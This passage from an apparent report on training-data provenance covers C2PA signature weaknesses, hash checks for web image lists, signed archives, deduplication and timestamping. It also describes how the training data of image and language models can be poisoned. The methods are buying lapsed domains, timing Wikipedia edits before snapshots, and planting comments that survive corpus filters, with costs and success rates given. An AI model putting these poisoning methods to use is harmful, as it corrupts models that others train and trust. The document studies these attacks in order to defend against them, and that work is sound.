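C2PA's formal status has some practical importance because the Code refers to standards bodies, but sources disagree about that status. The EBU (2025), the European broadcasters' association, expected ISO certification by 2025 or 2026. A related draft on PDF files, listed by Serbia's standards institute in *Authenticity of information* (ISS, 2025), already referred to Content Credentials "as formalized in ISO 22144". But Golaszewski and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that C2PA "is not a government or international standard".

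Golaszewski and colleagues appear to be right. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has a project numbered 22144, and in early 2025 ISO's *Authenticity of Information* listed it as a draft international standard that national members were considering. It was on a fast track, so a favourable vote would have sent it straight to publication. At least one body that ISO consulted, the information scientists' association ASIS&T, answered "no" with comments, as its *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records. The German standards body, DIN, has two entries for the project. *Authenticity of information* (2025) lists it as a committee draft, which normally comes earlier, and the other lists it as a draft international standard. Neither shows a published standard. The claims that it is already a standard probably come from people who expected the fast track to succeed.

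Publication would be of limited help with training permissions because the draft describes C2PA's own architecture, and the coalition has moved the training assertion out of it. A photographer's refusal to allow training would still need separate recognition, either from a standards body or through inclusion on the Commission's list.

### The April 2026 security analysis

If the manifest of the flooded-street photograph survives and reaches the developer, the next question is how far the developer can trust a successful validation. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators (programs that check manifests) and the coalition's programme for certifying products. They also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of the core protocols, modelling the messages mathematically and searching for ways an attacker could make honest parties disagree.

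They found that the specification makes two security claims. A validator should detect tampering with the manifest, and it should detect changes to the parts of the file that the manifest protects. They argue that a trustworthy system needs three further properties:

- The signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp.
- Validators that follow the same version of the specification and use the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
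- A change to any bit of the file is detectable, including metadata outside the manifest.

In their judgement C2PA achieves none of the five.

The most damaging failure, as the Nikon case showed, is that validators don't have to check for revoked certificates. The specification allows only one method of checking, in which the validator queries the certification authority about a particular certificate. It forbids downloading a list of all revoked certificates, a method Golaszewski and colleagues consider better for privacy. A developer assembling a corpus isn't bound by either choice and can keep its own list of revoked certificates and store the signing certificate with every image. When a camera maker announces a revocation, a single database query finds all the affected pictures.

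Timestamps are harder to repair from outside. A trusted timestamp protects the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. Validators then show the new date without warning that it may not be the original. An honest timestamping authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement should normally make a picture look newer than it is. A developer who wants photographs that predate image generators might therefore reject some genuine ones. Worse, a genuine signature could lose the evidence that it was made before its certificate was revoked.

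Different validators also give conflicting results, sometimes about whether an image is AI-generated. Two developers acting in good faith could apply the same filter to the same crawl with different validators and end up with different corpora. They can prevent this by choosing one validator, fixing its version and trust list, and recording both with the results.

The unprotected parts of a file can affect training. Image models generally learn from pictures paired with text, and a developer may take that text from a caption in the file's metadata. If the signature doesn't cover the caption, someone can change "flooded street in Valencia" to "flooded street in Venice" and the signature will still verify. C2PA lets signers put the same information into assertions, which the signature does cover, and a careful developer would use only that copy.

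Credentials also expire. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Federal law requires election records to be kept for 22 months. Training corpora can remain in use longer than that, so an auditor who re-runs the checks may find that images the developer validated now fail. The developer should validate each image on arrival, then sign and timestamp the result.

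Most of the published examples involve single images, so they prove that the failures can happen but don't show how often. Two of IPTC's 15 manifests were invalid without any attack. One of the analysts, Neal Krawetz, is a long-standing critic of C2PA who, according to Goedecke, seems to lead the opposition to it, but other people can repeat the tests with public tools.

C2PA's fullest answer to its critics dates from September 2025, so it addresses earlier versions of these complaints. The coalition says its certificates are the same well-tested kind that browsers and PDF signatures use. It says timestamps are optional because cameras are often offline, and that software can add one later if the certificate has not yet expired. Signers can also store proof that their certificate was valid when they signed. On faulty products, C2PA points to the certification programme, which began in 2025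 and, it says, holds makers to defined security requirements.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound but object to how the specification puts it together. C2PA's remedies for expiry work, but only for signers who use them, and the Arizona image shows that some don't. The two sides disagree more sharply about certification, which the coalition presents as an assurance of correct behaviour. The analysts found that it rests largely on what makers report about themselves, with no examination of source code. A corpus builder should give the badge little weight until independent laboratories test the products.

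Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the analysts' suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. Errors matter less when choosing training pictures, because one wrongly accepted photograph among millions does little harm, unless the developer has to defend that photograph in court.

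### Signing everything, or using what is signed

Goedecke argues that even a flawless C2PA would be of little use until nearly every image is signed. If cameras rarely sign and AI tools usually do, anyone who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph can delete the manifest, leaving an unsigned file like most others on the web. A missing signature is suspicious only when it is rare. By his account, FotoForensics, an image-analysis site, processes 900,000 images a year, of which about 600 are signed, and nearly all of those are AI-generated. He thinks universal signing is achievable, but only after every camera and phone maker signs by default and every social network preserves the manifests. Manifests add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. At 100 kilobytes each, a billion images would need an extra 100 terabytes of storage.

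Camera makers are adding signatures to photographs, but they don't all use the same scheme. Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, and Sony's cameras can sign still images at capture. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory, who had campaigned for such features for more than a decade, welcomed it in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). However, it is a camera mode on a single model, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes it as moving trust away from C2PA and towards Apple's own signature. A crawler would have to recognise both schemes.

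The usual reply to Goedecke is that signatures can be useful without exposing fakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". On that view, a developer can use signed pictures as a positive list and ignore the unsigned majority. This works better for developers, who can choose what to include in a corpus, than for social networks, which have to decide what to tell viewers about every post.

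The reply is sound in principle but yields very little at present. At IPTC's November rate, a crawl of a million lead photographs from news sites would contain about 5,400 with manifests. If the mix of signers resembled July's, more than a third of those would come from OpenAI and few or none directly from a camera. The list would also be skewed because, as a report by the World Privacy Forum notes, not all creators want their media to identify them. A photographer working under a hostile government, for example, has good reason to strip all metadata.

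For now, manifests on crawled images are probably more useful for excluding images than for selecting them. A developer who wants fewer AI-generated pictures can discard those that OpenAI signed, with little risk of losing real photographs. Such labels should become more common, because the AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, with four months' grace for systems already on the market. The Act places no similar duty on camera makers. This filter will miss every AI image whose manifest a platform has stripped, and some AI images have valid manifests that present them as human work.

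A developer who wants signed photographs would do better to ask the newspaper for them. It may still have the file the photographer sent, with both manifests intact, on a server the crawler never reaches.

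## Hash lists for web image collections

Many teams that train image models start from a collection that someone else has assembled instead of crawling the web themselves. The largest of these collections contain no images. LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, is a table of about five billion rows, each holding the web address of an image and a caption. Every user has to download the images again from the websites that host them.

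*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes how curators make these tables. They search Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images and copy each one's address and alt text, the short description a page's author writes for people who can't see the image. They then download the images, score and filter them, and publish the remaining addresses and alt text without the images.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, attribute this practice to storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, followed LAION's example with 122 million documents from German academic websites, because European copyright law is much less settled on redistributing a curated corpus than on mining one.

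As a result, two teams can train on "LAION-5B" but use different images. Suppose a curator lists the photograph of the flooded street in January. By June the newspaper may have recompressed it, put another picture at the same address or deleted it. The caption in the table doesn't change, so a replacement picture is paired with the original's caption.

Deletions add up quickly. CityPulse, a research project on urban change, published identifiers for 8,846 street panoramas in January 2024. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) reports that only 4,526 still worked in August 2026. Some users replace the missing images. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that rebuilds part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster images, and replaces each dead link with another from the list until it has exactly 100,000 pictures. Two runs a year apart would produce collections of the same size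 with different contents.

The missing images also differ a little from the rest. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 failed downloads with 1,000 successful ones from CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images. On average, the missing images were slightly larger, showed more faces and matched their captions better.

### Content that changes after listing

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could replace images in a web collection after they were listed but before they were downloaded. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys a lapsed domain controls what its old addresses deliver. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION list, or about 40,000 images. Anyone who downloaded the collection afterwards would have received the buyer's pictures for those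 addresses, paired with the original captions.

The attack matters only if people still download old lists. To check whether they do, the team bought six lapsed domains from each of ten collections, answered every image request with an error message, and counted the requests. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases, and made it flag a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90 per cent.

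They found no evidence that anyone had done this in practice. In Conceptual Captions, a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images, only one domain had both a new owner and new content, and the owner was a domain trader who used it to show advertisements.

Carlini and colleagues' other attack targets Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its periodic snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when the snapshot program reached it. An attacker could predict that moment and edit the article shortly before it. The researchers made no edits themselves, but they estimated from the timing of earlier snapshots and 18 months of reversed edits that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of the documents in English Wikipedia. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was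 25.3 per cent.

The estimate is conservative about timing, but it favors the attacker by assuming that Wikipedia would let them edit every article. Carlini and colleagues concede that rate limits and bans would probably prevent this. An attacker targeting only a few dozen articles would have much less trouble with these restrictions.

### Checking every image against its hash

To guard against changed images, the curator computes each image's SHA-256 hash when first downloading it and adds the hash to the table. The user's downloader later hashes the bytes it receives and discards the image if the hashes differ. Five billion 32-byte hashes take up 160 gigabytes, which is very little compared with the images.

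COYO-700M, a list of 747 million images, took nearly a year to collect. On its release day, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. A hash computed that day could have recorded the attacker's picture as the genuine one, so curators need to hash the same bytes that they filter.

The defence also assumes that the list's maintainer is honest. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs, like those for website certificates, to expose a maintainer who gives different lists to different people. A signed Merkle root would also let two teams confirm that they started from the same list by comparing 32 bytes.

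The main drawback is the number of images that fail the check. Carlini and colleagues had the original Conceptual Captions files from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023:

| Conceptual Captions | Images | Share of the 2018 list |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Online with the original hash | 1.1 million | 33% |
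| Online with a different hash | 1.8 million | 55% |

Strict checking would discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million surviving images, or about 62 per cent. The count doesn't show how many of the discarded images had only harmless changes.

Some indirect evidence suggests that many were harmless. When the team searched this collection for attacks, comparing exact hashes turned up two more suspicious domains than comparing the images' appearance. Both domains' registrations had lapsed only temporarily, and the original owners had re-encoded the images. But the search covered only domains with more than ten images and an apparent change of ownership, so it would have missed an owner who swapped the pictures.

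Suppose an attacker controls 0.01 per cent of the list, or 330 images. Strict checking would remove them all, but it would discard about 5,500 images for each poisoned one. A developer with billions of images might accept that, but one who needs pictures of rare birds might not. The losses would probably be uneven. If a busy site recompresses its whole archive, all of those images fail the check, while images on a site untouched since 2018 pass.

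Changes seem to be common in larger collections too. Carlini and colleagues didn't have the original LAION-400M files, so they compared numerical summaries of the images' content instead. About 175 million images appeared to have changed between November 2021 and April 2022, but the figure had risen only to 183 million by August. If changes on websites had caused most of the difference, it should have kept growing at a similar rate, so part of the initial jump may come from differences in how the two teams processed the images.

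### Newer measurements

A more recent hash comparison for a large image collection is hard to find. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes close. By 3 April 2026 the researchers had tried 372 million addresses from DataComp, a project that builds its training sets from CommonPool, and 76.1 per cent had returned a file. Their records have a field for each source image's SHA-256 hash, but they report no match rate.

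The closest recent equivalent is a test of PDFs. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to download a sample of 10,000 PDFs from their index, which dates from 2012 to 2025. About 40 per cent were still available, and 56 per cent of those were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files. Strict checking would discard the other 44 per cent of the surviving PDFs, compared with 62 per cent of the Conceptual Captions images. The difference makes sense, since websites have less reason to recompress PDFs than images.

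The same experiment shows why curators should hash the original file. The identifiers in the German index are hashes of extracted text, which for PDFs comes from a text-recognition program that can give different output for the same file. Repeating the extraction reproduced the stored text exactly for only 36 per cent of the unchanged PDFs. A user who checked only the text hash would wrongly conclude that most of the unchanged PDFs had changed.

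### Perceptual hashes

Matching by perceptual hash, a kind of fingerprint that C2PA's soft bindings can use, would keep more images. The common version, pHash, reduces the picture to its broadest patterns of light and dark and turns these into a short string of bits. Recompressing or resizing the photograph of the flooded street changes few or none of those bits. A program accepts the picture if the number of differing bits is below a chosen limit. COYO-700M supplies such hashes.

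Such a check still rejects some harmless changes. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) used pHash to remove duplicates from a large image collection and found that flipping or cropping a picture could change as many bits of the hash as replacing it with an unrelated one. No limit on changed bits therefore reliably separated altered copies from different pictures.

A perceptual hash check can also accept harmful changes, because perceptual hashes leave out most of a picture's detail by design. An attacker can change that detail, or adjust a different picture until its hash is close enough to the listed one. Carlini and colleagues point to published attacks of this kind and conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent poisoning.

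Neural networks trained to recognise copies are more reliable when images have been flipped or cropped. Aubin and colleagues used one called SSCD, at a setting for which its developers report 90 per cent precision. About one in ten of the pairs it matched in the developers' benchmark were therefore not copies. This is good enough for removing duplicates but weak protection against someone trying to fool the network.

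A developer could combine the methods by accepting all exact matches, and accepting pictures that matched only perceptually if their domains had kept the same owner since the listing. Carlini and colleagues used roughly this ownership test in their search for attacks. The combination would keep many recompressed pictures and exclude those on newly bought domains. It would not help if someone broke into a website without buying it, and the developer would have to look up many domains, since LAION-400M alone has 5.6 million.

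### What the usual downloader does

Most people who download these collections use Beaumont's free program *img2dataset* (2021). It accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the domains that Carlini and colleagues bought, so they gave it an option to check SHA-256 hashes.

The program computes a SHA-256 hash of every raw image by default and stores it with the metadata. It compares that hash with the published one only if the user turns on the check and specifies which table column holds the published hashes. The *img2dataset* documentation recommends the check to people who want to be "extra safe" but warns that some of the discarded images are "still good". Its example uses MD5, an older hash function. Researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so SHA-256 is the better choice where a collection offers both.

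With the default settings, the program then resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, adds white borders where the shape doesn't fit, and saves the result as a new JPEG. It keeps the address, the caption, the original dimensions and the camera's EXIF data, but the re-encoding would remove or invalidate an embedded C2PA manifest. It also skips images whose server sends a header refusing AI use, unless the user turns this check off.

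The stored hash matches the bytes downloaded from the website, which the program has since replaced with its own JPEG. An auditor who later opens the training set therefore can't recompute the published hash from the file on disk, and has to trust the developer's claim that the check took place.

The developer can close the gap by using the program's setting to keep the original files. According to the documentation, an average original takes about 130 kilobytes and a resized copy about 30, so keeping the originals requires roughly four times the storage. To use less storage, the developer can instead hash the new JPEG as well and sign a record that links the two hashes.

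### Which collections publish hashes

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten collections in their study added or adopted the recommended checks. Practice still varies:

| Collection | Hash of the image file | Checking by users |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig and FaceScrub (celebrity faces) | Yes | One of the six most popular download scripts for each collection supports it |
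| Conceptual Captions (3 million and 12 million), LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256, added after the warning | Optional in img2dataset, off by default |
| CommonPool | SHA-256 | Optional in img2dataset, off by default |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash only | Does not stop a determined attacker |
| MMC4-FF and OBELISC | None when Carlini and colleagues checked | Not possible |

The last two appeared after the first version of the warning. A column of hashes can also be misleading. LAION-5B originally came with hashes of each image's web address and caption text, so the hashes stay the same even if the picture changes.

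*DataComp* (2023) describes CommonPool's hashes as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". Its recommended download settings also blur faces automatically to protect privacy. A blurred image cannot match the hash of the original, so here too the check has to happen during the download.

Nobody seems to have counted how many users turn the check on. The older face collections are a discouraging precedent, because they had hashes for years and most download scripts ignored them. Users also have little incentive to check, since checking shrinks their dataset immediately and the attack it prevents has not yet appeared. Turning the check on by default for collections that supply hashes would probably help more than publishing more hashes, although many users would complain about missing images.

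### Signed snapshots and bad edits

Hashes don't help with the attack on Wikipedia. If the Wikimedia Foundation signed every snapshot, a developer could confirm that a copy matched what the foundation published. But the copy would still include any false sentence that was on a page when the snapshot was taken, even if a volunteer removed it ten minutes later.

The remedy is to give moderators more time to catch malicious edits. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't predict when the program will reach a given page. If vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, they estimate that this would protect 89.5 per cent of articles from a malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Moderators would then catch 90 per cent of bad edits,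 compared with 50 per cent if the wait were five minutes. Both measures work less well for neglected articles and for languages with few moderators.

Some dataset builders already wait before downloading new images. For *Public Domain 12M*, Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) read the list of new images on Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's media library, and downloaded them two weeks later.

### Hosting the files centrally

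Public Domain 12M also avoids the problem of changing links, because its maker, the company Spawning, hosts the images itself. Spawning downloaded 38 million images from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist, and kept 12.4 million. The sources label all of them as public domain or as free of copyright restrictions under the CC0 waiver, so Spawning can redistribute them. Everyone who downloads the same version should get the same files, so exact hashes work without discarding any images.

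A host can build the check into the dataset's address. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of photographs for detecting dog droppings, is available through content-addressed storage, which derives a dataset's identifier from a hash of its contents. If the host changes a single bit of the data, the identifier changes.

Link lists leave the websites that host the images to supply the bandwidth for downloads. Meyer and colleagues point out that many of these websites belong to public institutions, which may respond by closing off their collections. At 130 kilobytes per image, one full download of LAION-400M comes to about 53 terabytes. Carlini and colleagues counted at least ten downloads a month, so a single host serving all the images would have had to deliver more than 500 terabytes every month.

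Coverage is also limited, since public-domain pictures over-represent Western countries and older subjects, and 12.4 million is small compared with five billion. Aubin and colleagues built a larger collection, MONET, which offers 103.8 million images for download, about 65 million of them from the LAION and COYO lists. They excluded pictures from well-known stock-photo agencies but state that these exclusions are "not a representation of legal clearance". A host that distributes such images takes on a legal risk that LAION avoids by publishing only links.

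Link lists also have an advantage for the people in the pictures. Someone who deletes a family photograph from a personal website removes it from all future downloads, even without knowing that the list exists. A hosted copy remains until the host takes it down. Spawning lets anyone flag an image, hides it during a review, and then either restores it or substitutes a similar one. Because these substitutions also change the collection over time, Spawning logs the changes to each item. A developer who trains on the collection should record its version, ideally with a signed Merkle root.

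Hosted files can also differ from their sources. Nearly 2 per cent of the Wikimedia Commons photographs relied on metadata to display upright, and Spawning corrected the rotation in its copies. A matching hash therefore ties such a photograph to Spawning's version, not Wikimedia's. If Spawning published hashes of both versions, anyone could confirm which Wikimedia file it started from, as long as Wikimedia kept that file unchanged.

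## Crawled web text and timestamped archives

Text corpora mostly avoid the problem of changing links, because a crawler saves each page when it visits and developers work from the saved copy. Developers lose track of origins later, when they convert the pages to plain text and discard most of the text. Suppose the newspaper that published the photograph of the flooded street also ran an article about the flood and signed the web page, and Common Crawl's crawler fetched the page some weeks later.

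### From web page to tokens

The newspaper's server sends the page over an encrypted connection, and the crawler writes the response into an archive file. After extracting the text, filtering it and removing near-duplicates, a developer's software converts what remains into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model trains on. A hash or signature can bind something at each step, but the next step usually discards part of it:

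| Step | What a hash or signature can bind | What the next step destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | The bytes in transit, but only for the two computers involved | The session keys, which most crawlers don't keep |
| Archive record | The server's response, its headers and the time of capture | The HTML, and any signature that covers it |
| Text extraction | The output of one version of one extraction program | Every document that fails a filter |
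| Quality filter | The same text, if the filter accepts or rejects documents whole | All but one of the copies |
| Near-duplicate removal | The surviving copy | The text as a readable file with its own name and address |
| Conversion to tokens | A sequence of numbers | Any direct link between a document and the finished model |

The archive record is the best place to attach evidence because it still holds the server's exact response, but hashes can mislead even here. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) points out that crawlers request different kinds of compression and that the usual hash covers the compressed bytes. Two crawlers can therefore save the same article and record different hashes.

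After extraction, nobody can check the newspaper's signature against the text alone. An auditor would have to rerun the extraction on the saved page, using the same version of the extraction program.

A signed page can also contain text that the signer didn't write. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether attackers could get text into a corpus by posting comments on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the saved pages with planted questions and answers, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

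Extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Of the pages that carried them, 28.8 per cent passed simple rules on length, repetition and symbols, 40.4 per cent of those passed an English-language filter, and 47.1 per cent of those that remained passed a quality filter. Multiplying all five figures gives 0.13 per cent of crawled pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. If the newspaper signs the whole page, its signature also covers the readers' comments, so it would do better to sign the article separately.

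### Why an encrypted connection proves nothing to outsiders

The crawler connects to the newspaper over TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) explains why a recording of that session can't later prove what the newspaper had published.

At the start of a session, the newspaper's server signs some set-up data to prove its identity to the crawler, but this signature doesn't cover the article. The server and crawler then agree on shared secret keys, which the server uses to protect each chunk of the page with a short authentication code. The crawler checks each code with the same keys, and its operator can trust the result only because they know the crawler didn't make the code. But anyone who can check a code can also make one, so a dishonest operator could write a false article, attach a valid code and present it as the newspaper's work.

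DECO and similar systems add a third computer, called the verifier. The crawler and the verifier each hold part of the secret key, and together they run the crawler's side of the connection using multi-party computation, a technique for calculating with a combined secret that neither party learns. The crawler must commit to the response before it receives the missing part of the key, so it can't use the full key to forge a code for a different response. The website needs no new software.

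If the verifier then signs a statement about the session for other people, it acts as a notary. TLSNotary (2026), an open-source project that builds such a system, describes a notary as a verifier that someone else runs. Anyone who later relies on the statement has to trust the notary, and *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) calls this trust absolute. If an AI developer runs both the crawler and the notary, outsiders have only the developer's word that the statement is true.

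Using TLSNotary for a crawl would take a lot of bandwidth. According to its documentation, written before an upgrade planned for 2025, each session was expected to upload about 25 megabytes, plus 10 for every kilobyte sent to the website and 0.04 for every kilobyte received. A one-kilobyte request for a 100-kilobyte page comes to 39 megabytes. For a billion such pages, the crawler would upload 39 petabytes to obtain 100 terabytes of content. According to the same documentation, the tool works only with TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol that most websites still accept.

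In a faster design, the verifier acts as a proxy that forwards the traffic (TLSNotary, 2026), and the crawler then proves that the traffic matches the page. In TLSNotary's tests, published in May 2026, this took 1 to 2 seconds for a two-kilobyte response, compared with 3 to 15 seconds for the original method. The faster proof is safe only if the crawler can't interfere with the network between the proxy and the website. Websites may also block the proxy if it runs in a data centre.

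Crawlers can also reduce the data TLSNotary needs by revealing the entire response, which suits public pages well. TLSNotary can then skip a demanding proof, and the amount of data needed for the response no longer grows with its length. But in the documentation's figures, the response accounted for only 4 of the 39 megabytes.

For a newspaper article, most of this machinery is probably unnecessary. It mainly lets people prove things about private data, such as a bank balance, without showing the notary everything. Nobody needs to hide a public article, so the notary could download the page itself and sign what it received. Two or three independent crawlers that did this would provide similar evidence with only a few extra downloads. Their copies would differ whenever a website served different advertisements, and a hostile website could recognise crawlers and send them a special version.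 A notarised connection doesn't solve the last problem either, since it proves only what the server sent to one visitor.

### Signed web archives

An easier option is for the archiver to sign the saved pages. Webrecorder's *WACZ Signing and Verification* describes how to do this for WACZ, a file format that packages archived pages. Each package includes a list of its files' hashes, and the archiver signs the hash of that list, so one signature can cover thousands of pages.

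In the stronger of its two versions, the archiver signs with a key whose certificate names a web domain, and a timestamping authority stamps the signature. The verifier checks that the stamp falls within ten minutes of the claimed creation time. The weaker version includes only a public key, so the verifier has to find out elsewhere whose key it is. Both versions require trust in the archiver, or in an observer who signs for it, because the original web server did not sign anything.

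Signed web archives are already in use on a small scale. Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023) describes an AP News article with an embedded tweet that Starling Lab had archived and signed. Readers can check who archived the tweet and when, even if its author deletes it.

A newspaper could remove the need to trust an archiver by serving its pages as signed exchanges, a format in which the server signs the content itself. Its server would have to support the format, and the crawler would have to keep the signature.

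Auditors also need the archive's stored files, because the pages that archives display often produce different hashes each time they are downloaded. Aturban and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives 39 times each over 442 days, and hashed every page together with its images and scripts. Although an archived page should never change, 88.45 per cent gave more than one hash. The archives had rewritten links, added banners, or replaced missing images with the nearest available version. Developers who use Common Crawl's files avoid this problem, but most public archives don't let outsiders download theirs.

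### One signed article and 40 copies

Suppose 40 other websites copy the flood article without the signature, some with a new headline or an extra line at the end, and the crawler saves all 41 versions.

Developers commonly look for near-duplicates with MinHash. It treats each document as a set of overlapping five-word sequences and defines the similarity of two documents, *s*, as the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. Comparing every pair in a billion documents would take too long, so the program runs each document's sequences through a hash function and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result is *s*.

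The program repeats this with, say, 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight results agree in at least one group. For documents with similarity *s*, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is more than 99.9 per cent at a similarity of 0.9, about 77 per cent at 0.75 and only 5 per cent at 0.5. The 41 versions of the flood article would almost certainly form one group of duplicates.

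The program then keeps one version. If it chooses at random from a signed article and its 40 copies, the signed version survives one time in 41, or about 2.4 per cent of the time. If it keeps whichever version it reads first, the outcome depends on the order of the files.

To keep the signed copy when duplicates are removed, the developer has to check signatures before extraction, while the original bytes are still available. The software must then keep the result with the text, along with the signer's name and the hash of the saved page, and the duplicate remover must prefer documents with a valid signature. It should never keep an unsigned copy and attach the newspaper's record to it, because a near-duplicate can contain changes the newspaper didn't sign, such as "200 homes" instead of "20 homes".

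This preference also gives copycats a reason to sign. If a content farm signed its copy, the preference would no longer favour the newspaper's original, so the developer should favour only signers it has vetted. If two vetted signers sign the same article, the earlier trusted timestamp is a reasonable tie-breaker, provided the newspaper timestamps its articles when it publishes them.

If the signed page forbids AI training, the developer has to group it with its 40 copies before removing anything, then apply the refusal to all 41. If the developer removes the signed page first, one of the copies will take its place without the refusal.

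Keeping the addresses of the 40 discarded copies is also worthwhile, because nobody can reliably recover them later. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, note that when sources overlap, it is hard to tell from a model which ones its developer used. Developers have rarely kept such records. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, found that developers widely bundled data without tracking its original sources.

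None of these methods detects paraphrases. Suppose the newspaper wrote, "The river burst its banks shortly after midnight and flooded more than 200 homes," and another site published, "Over 200 houses were under water after the river overflowed just past midnight." The sentences report the same facts but share no three-word sequence, so their similarity is zero. If ten of the 40 sites had rewritten the article this way, the corpus would contain the signed article and up to ten unsigned versions of it.

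Software that compares meaning could catch some of these, but it might also merge two reporters' independent accounts of the same flood. Rewriting also preserves false claims. When Graf and colleagues ran planted text through the kind of AI rewriting that some developers apply to their corpora, strings of gibberish disappeared but about two-thirds of the planted claims remained.

### Timestamping whole archives

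Some developers care less about who published a text than about when it appeared, because they want writing from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, after which machine-written prose became common on the web. A timestamp from before then would help them identify such writing, and with a Merkle tree, a single timestamp can cover an entire archive.

Bitcoin developer Peter Todd built OpenTimestamps, a free timestamping service. It gathers hashes from many users into a Merkle tree and puts the root into a transaction on Bitcoin's public ledger. Each block of the ledger contains the hash of the previous block and takes a lot of computation to produce. Changing an old root would mean redoing that computation for its block and every later one, so users don't need to trust an authority for the date.

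Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes the largest demonstration. In 2017, Todd combined the hashes of 750 million Internet Archive files into one tree and timestamped it with one transaction. The proof for any one file needs only about 30 hashes.

The title of Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology* overstates what was timestamped. The article reported that the tree covered books, films, songs and software, but not yet the Wayback Machine's page snapshots, the part of the Archive most like a training crawl. Mastodon user verpcr later complained that the web page with the timestamps had been down for more than five years. Todd replied that there had been no progress on working with the Archive, and that he thought some of its staff refused to have anything to do with Bitcoin.

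The root is still on the ledger, but it isn't enough to verify a particular book. Somebody must also have kept that book's 30 hashes, or enough of the original list to rebuild the tree. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) proposes a standard way to check such proofs without contacting the service that issued them. Users who had saved their own proof files could then check them even if the service's website had shut down.

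A second example is *timestamping through the Singularity*, a LessWrong post that timestamps the download lists for two pirate libraries, which hold about 90 million scientific articles and 7 million books. The lists contain hashes of the files, so the author didn't have to download roughly 100 terabytes. Those hashes use SHA-1, an older function with known weaknesses, and the proofs will work only if people preserve the lists, the proofs and at least some of the books. The same timestamp also covers other lists, including one from October 2023, so it was made too late to show that any of the books existed before ChatGPT.

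Archives have done little of this. Aturban and colleagues reviewed several projects that put archive hashes on public ledgers and found that all were still proofs of concept. One of them, WARChain, hashes the text extracted from a page instead of the page itself, which would be useful for text corpora if developers used the same extraction program.

Common Crawl still offers its crawls from before 2022. Timestamping them today would make later tampering detectable, but it would prove only that they existed by December 2026. To establish an earlier date, a developer has to trust the archive's own records or find an old copy of the data's hash in another dated source.

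In 2018, an American television host claimed that someone had fabricated old posts, either on her blog or in the Internet Archive's copies of it. The Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Timestamps from the day of each capture could have shown whether the archived copies had changed since. They couldn't have shown whether someone had broken into the blog earlier, because a timestamp doesn't identify the writer. An early date also doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, since spam programs and machine translation were producing web text long before 2022.

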